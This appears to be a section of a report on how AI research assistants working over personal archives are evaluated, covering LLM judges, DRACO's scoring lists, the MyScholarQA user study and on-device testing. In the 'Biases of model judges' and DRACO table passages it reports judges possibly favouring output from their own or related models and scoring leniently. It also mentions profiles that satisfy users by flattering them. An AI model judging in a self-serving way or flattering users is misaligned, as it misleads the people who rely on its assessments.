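GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed about citations 44% of the time, but the assessors were sometimes the ones who were wrong. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disagreements to another person. In cases where the original assessor hadn't seen GPT-4o's verdict, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o often chose "partly" when a passage was on the right theme but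 supported nothing in the sentence.

Model judges are better at comparing systems than at scoring single answers. When Pradeep and colleagues averaged scores over many questions, their automatic method ranked systems much as people did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. When they compared different systems' answers to the same question, τ averaged only 0.49, so the method put roughly one pair in four in the opposite order from people. The researchers call the method inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. Agreement rose to 0.66 when people edited the list of facts and the model only looked for them in the answers. A published ranking can therefore help someone choose between two assistants, but a model judge's score for one answer about their own year is much less reliable.

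*DRBench Pro* (November 2026), a test of professional research reports, also found close agreement with experts on overall quality. Its scores for 72 reports correlated at 0.78 to 0.83 with the experts' ratings of breadth, depth and quality. But an expert in a public subject can notice when a report leaves out something important, while only the owner of a personal archive knows it well enough to do that.

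### Biases of model judges

The earlier re-tests of GraphRAG showed that an answer's length and position can bias an LLM judge. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) also lists leniency and a preference for the judge's own output among the documented biases.

Automatic judges aren't always more lenient than people, however. In the 2024 round of TREC, GPT-4o was stricter, marking 27% of the facts as fully present in the answers where people marked 36%. In the 2025 round, the automatic judge was more lenient. Upadhyay and colleagues report scores for 20 systems that people and the judge both marked using the same lists of facts. The judge gave all 20 a higher score than people did, with an average of 34% compared with 25%. The questions and the judging model had both changed since 2024, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Nobody can therefore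 correct a judge's scores by assuming that it is always too generous or always too harsh.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of research summaries, found more than 70% agreement between its judge and people on every measure. When three different models did the judging, their scores differed most on coverage, which makes it harder to tell what an answer left out.

Human checks can also make a judge look more reliable than it is, because people who see a verdict first may accept it. Researchers call this the rubber-stamp effect. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people saw a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and called 97.5% of them reasonable. In the citation test, agreement was 56% when assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they could see GPT-4o's label, although the questions also differed between the two groups.

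### DRACO's expert-written scoring lists

A scoring list can award points for the facts an answer should contain and subtract points for errors. *DRACO* (2026), which the AI search company Perplexity published in February, uses such lists for 100 research tasks on the public web. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the lists with help from a language model. A first draft typically took 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert then reviewed it. If Perplexity's own research tool scored above 90% on a task, the list went back for revision. This happened for about 45% of the tasks.

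The finished lists average 39 criteria per task. About half concern facts, and the rest concern depth, presentation and citations. Each criterion has a weight, and about one in ten has a negative weight because it describes a mistake. Dangerous medical advice can cost up to 500 points. The score is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

limited to between 0 and 100%.

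In the March example, a list might award 10 points for each of the five meals and subtract 10 for reporting a meal that never took place. The three-sentence answer then scores (20 − 10)/50, or 20%, and the single sentence about Ben scores 10/50, also 20%. With these weights, reporting a false meal lowers the score as much as leaving out a real one. Someone who wants to remember everyone they should thank would probably set a smaller penalty than someone checking an expenses claim.

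Three judges marked the same systems with the same lists, and their scores differed widely. The table shows five of the seven systems.

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
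| OpenAI Deep Research with o3 (2025) | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |

*DRACO* describes the order of the systems as stable, which is true of the top four. Lower down, OpenAI's tool beats Claude Opus 4.5 by five points with one judge and loses to it by nine with another. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 12 points when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI's tool lost three. A judge's preference for text from related models could explain this, but so could other differences between the judges. Repeated runs of the same judge differed by less than half a point on average, so running one judge five times wouldn't have revealed the problem.

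Perplexity's system ranked first on a test that Perplexity built, which is a reason for caution. But the tasks started from questions on which users had been unhappy with Perplexity's answers, and under the 90% rule, tasks that were easy for its tool were removed or revised. Both choices probably made the test harder for Perplexity.

### Invented people and real ones

*DRACO* has the advantage of starting from real questions, but a language model rewrote them to remove personal information and add detail. Tests over personal archives usually go further and use an invented person, so it is unclear whether their scores hold for real people.

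There are reasons to doubt that the scores carry over to a real archive. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models that played survey respondents with given demographic traits. The models predicted individuals' answers no better than simple statistical methods did, and they greatly overstated how closely people's attitudes are tied to their demographics. More capable models had the same faults. If language models fill an invented archive in the same way, its owner will be too typical. A system could then correctly guess that a young father spends his Saturdays at the playground, and be marked right without having read the records.

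In *Towards Personalized Deep Research*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine 50 tasks with 25 profiles that they describe as authentic. This is more realistic, but a profile is a tidy description of a person, and a system that searches an archive has to work one out from thousands of records. ReQAP's weaker results on students' questions about their own data are another reason for caution in applying these scores to a real archive.

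### The MyScholarQA study

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built MyScholarQA, a research tool that tailors its reports to the reader, and tested it first on simulated users and then on real ones. The user picks some research papers, from which the tool infers a profile of what the user knows, believes and writes about. When the user asks a question, the tool suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a certain method. It writes the report after the user accepts, edits or rejects these suggestions.

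For the simulated test, the researchers paired questions from an existing benchmark with sets of papers by the same first author, and treated each set as a user. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) was the main judge. The results looked excellent:

- 97% of the profile statements were consistent with the papers they cited.
- The judge preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time.
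- The reports covered 91% of what a correct answer had to include, and the tool came first on three of five measures of report quality.

Five people who tried a preliminary version liked the tailored and generic suggestions about equally, an early hint that real users would differ.

In the main study, 21 computer science researchers used the tool in 90-minute sessions, with five papers and three questions of their own. They thought aloud while judging each profile statement, each suggestion and how well the report followed that suggestion. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. In the rest, Balepur and colleagues found nine common problems that their automatic measures had missed.

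Some of these would matter in a personal archive too. Profiles often generalized about the user from only a few of the papers, much as a summary might turn three messages about money into "you often worry about money". The most common complaint about the suggestions was that they were too narrow, and about the reports, that they were too vague. The reports highlighted the passages that followed each suggestion. When nothing was highlighted, some users concluded that no relevant material existed, although the tool may have failed to find or mark it.

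The researchers then tested whether better instructions would let model judges catch these problems. They gave four judges a definition of each problem, six examples and the same material the user had seen, and asked whether the user had been satisfied. The test included two liked items for every disliked one, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better. The researchers accept that other instructions or a specially trained judge might succeed.

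A user may be satisfied with an inaccurate profile because it flatters them. The participants also all worked in one field and supplied public papers, which are much tidier than chats and calendar entries. The study therefore can't show how much lower scores would be on real archives than on invented ones. It does show that a judge can agree with people on the things a test measures, as this one did 82–97% of the time in most checks, while the test leaves out things that matter to users.

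### Testing on the owner's device

Testing on real archives would help, but publishing one would expose other people as well as its owner. An inbox contains messages from friends, doctors and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Removing their names wouldn't protect them all, since a date and a diagnosis can be enough to identify somebody. It would also damage the test, because a system needs names to tell people apart. And once an archive is public, AI companies may train on it, and a later model could then answer from memory.

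A test can instead go to the archive, as it did when the students ran ReQAP on their laptops. A fuller version might work like this:

1. The owner installs the system and a small test program on their own computer.
2. The program picks a month and a question, such as the one about meals with friends. Before seeing any answer, the owner reads that month's records and lists the right facts. In the example archive, a month has about 200 records, which take about half an hour to read at ten seconds each.
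3. The system answers the question. Ordinary code compares dates and names with the owner's list, and the owner decides the doubtful cases.
4. The program sends the researchers only totals, such as "two of five meals found, one false meal", and no text from the records.

Researchers could then combine the totals from many owners. They would learn more from asking fifty people five questions each than from asking five people fifty questions each, because a system's accuracy can vary greatly from one archive to another, as it did in HippoCamp.

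This design has limits. The records stay on the device only if the model runs there, and a small local model's score is weak evidence of how well a large cloud model would do. Even a total can reveal something private if the question is about visits to a clinic. Outsiders can't recheck the owner's list, and people who volunteer half an hour may keep neater records than others. A test covering one month also can't show whether a system can keep track of records over ten years.

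### What the owner can check from memory

The owner's one advantage over every other judge is having lived through the events. They may know at once that the lunch with Carla never happened, that the Ben in the email is a colleague, or that they cancelled a dinner by phone, though no record shows it.

Memory helps much less with totals and omissions. Few people could say whether they ate with friends 180 or 200 times last year, or name all the friends they had lunch with in March. An unusual dinner is easier to remember than the tenth visit to the same café, so a list that contains the memorable occasions may seem complete. The owner can reject a false event from memory, but needs the records to confirm a count or a ranking.

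Memory can also interfere with checking citations. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some assessors marked a sentence as supported because they already knew it was true, although the cited passage didn't say so. An archive's owner is even more likely to do this. An owner who remembers that Ana paid may not notice that the cited calendar entry doesn't mention it, and may then trust the system's next citation too much.

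Many people never open the cited source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references.

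The figure seems to be even lower in ordinary use. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its results, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. The study counted clicks on only the first three sources, and many of these searches were probably too trivial for the answers to be worth checking.

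Both studies concern the public web. With a personal archive, people may check more carefully, because the answer is about their own life and an email is quicker to read than a web page. But they may also check less, because they expect to notice any mistake themselves. With every chatbot, the students hovered over citations more often than they clicked them, so a system might get more of its citations checked by showing the relevant line of the email beside the sentence that cites it.
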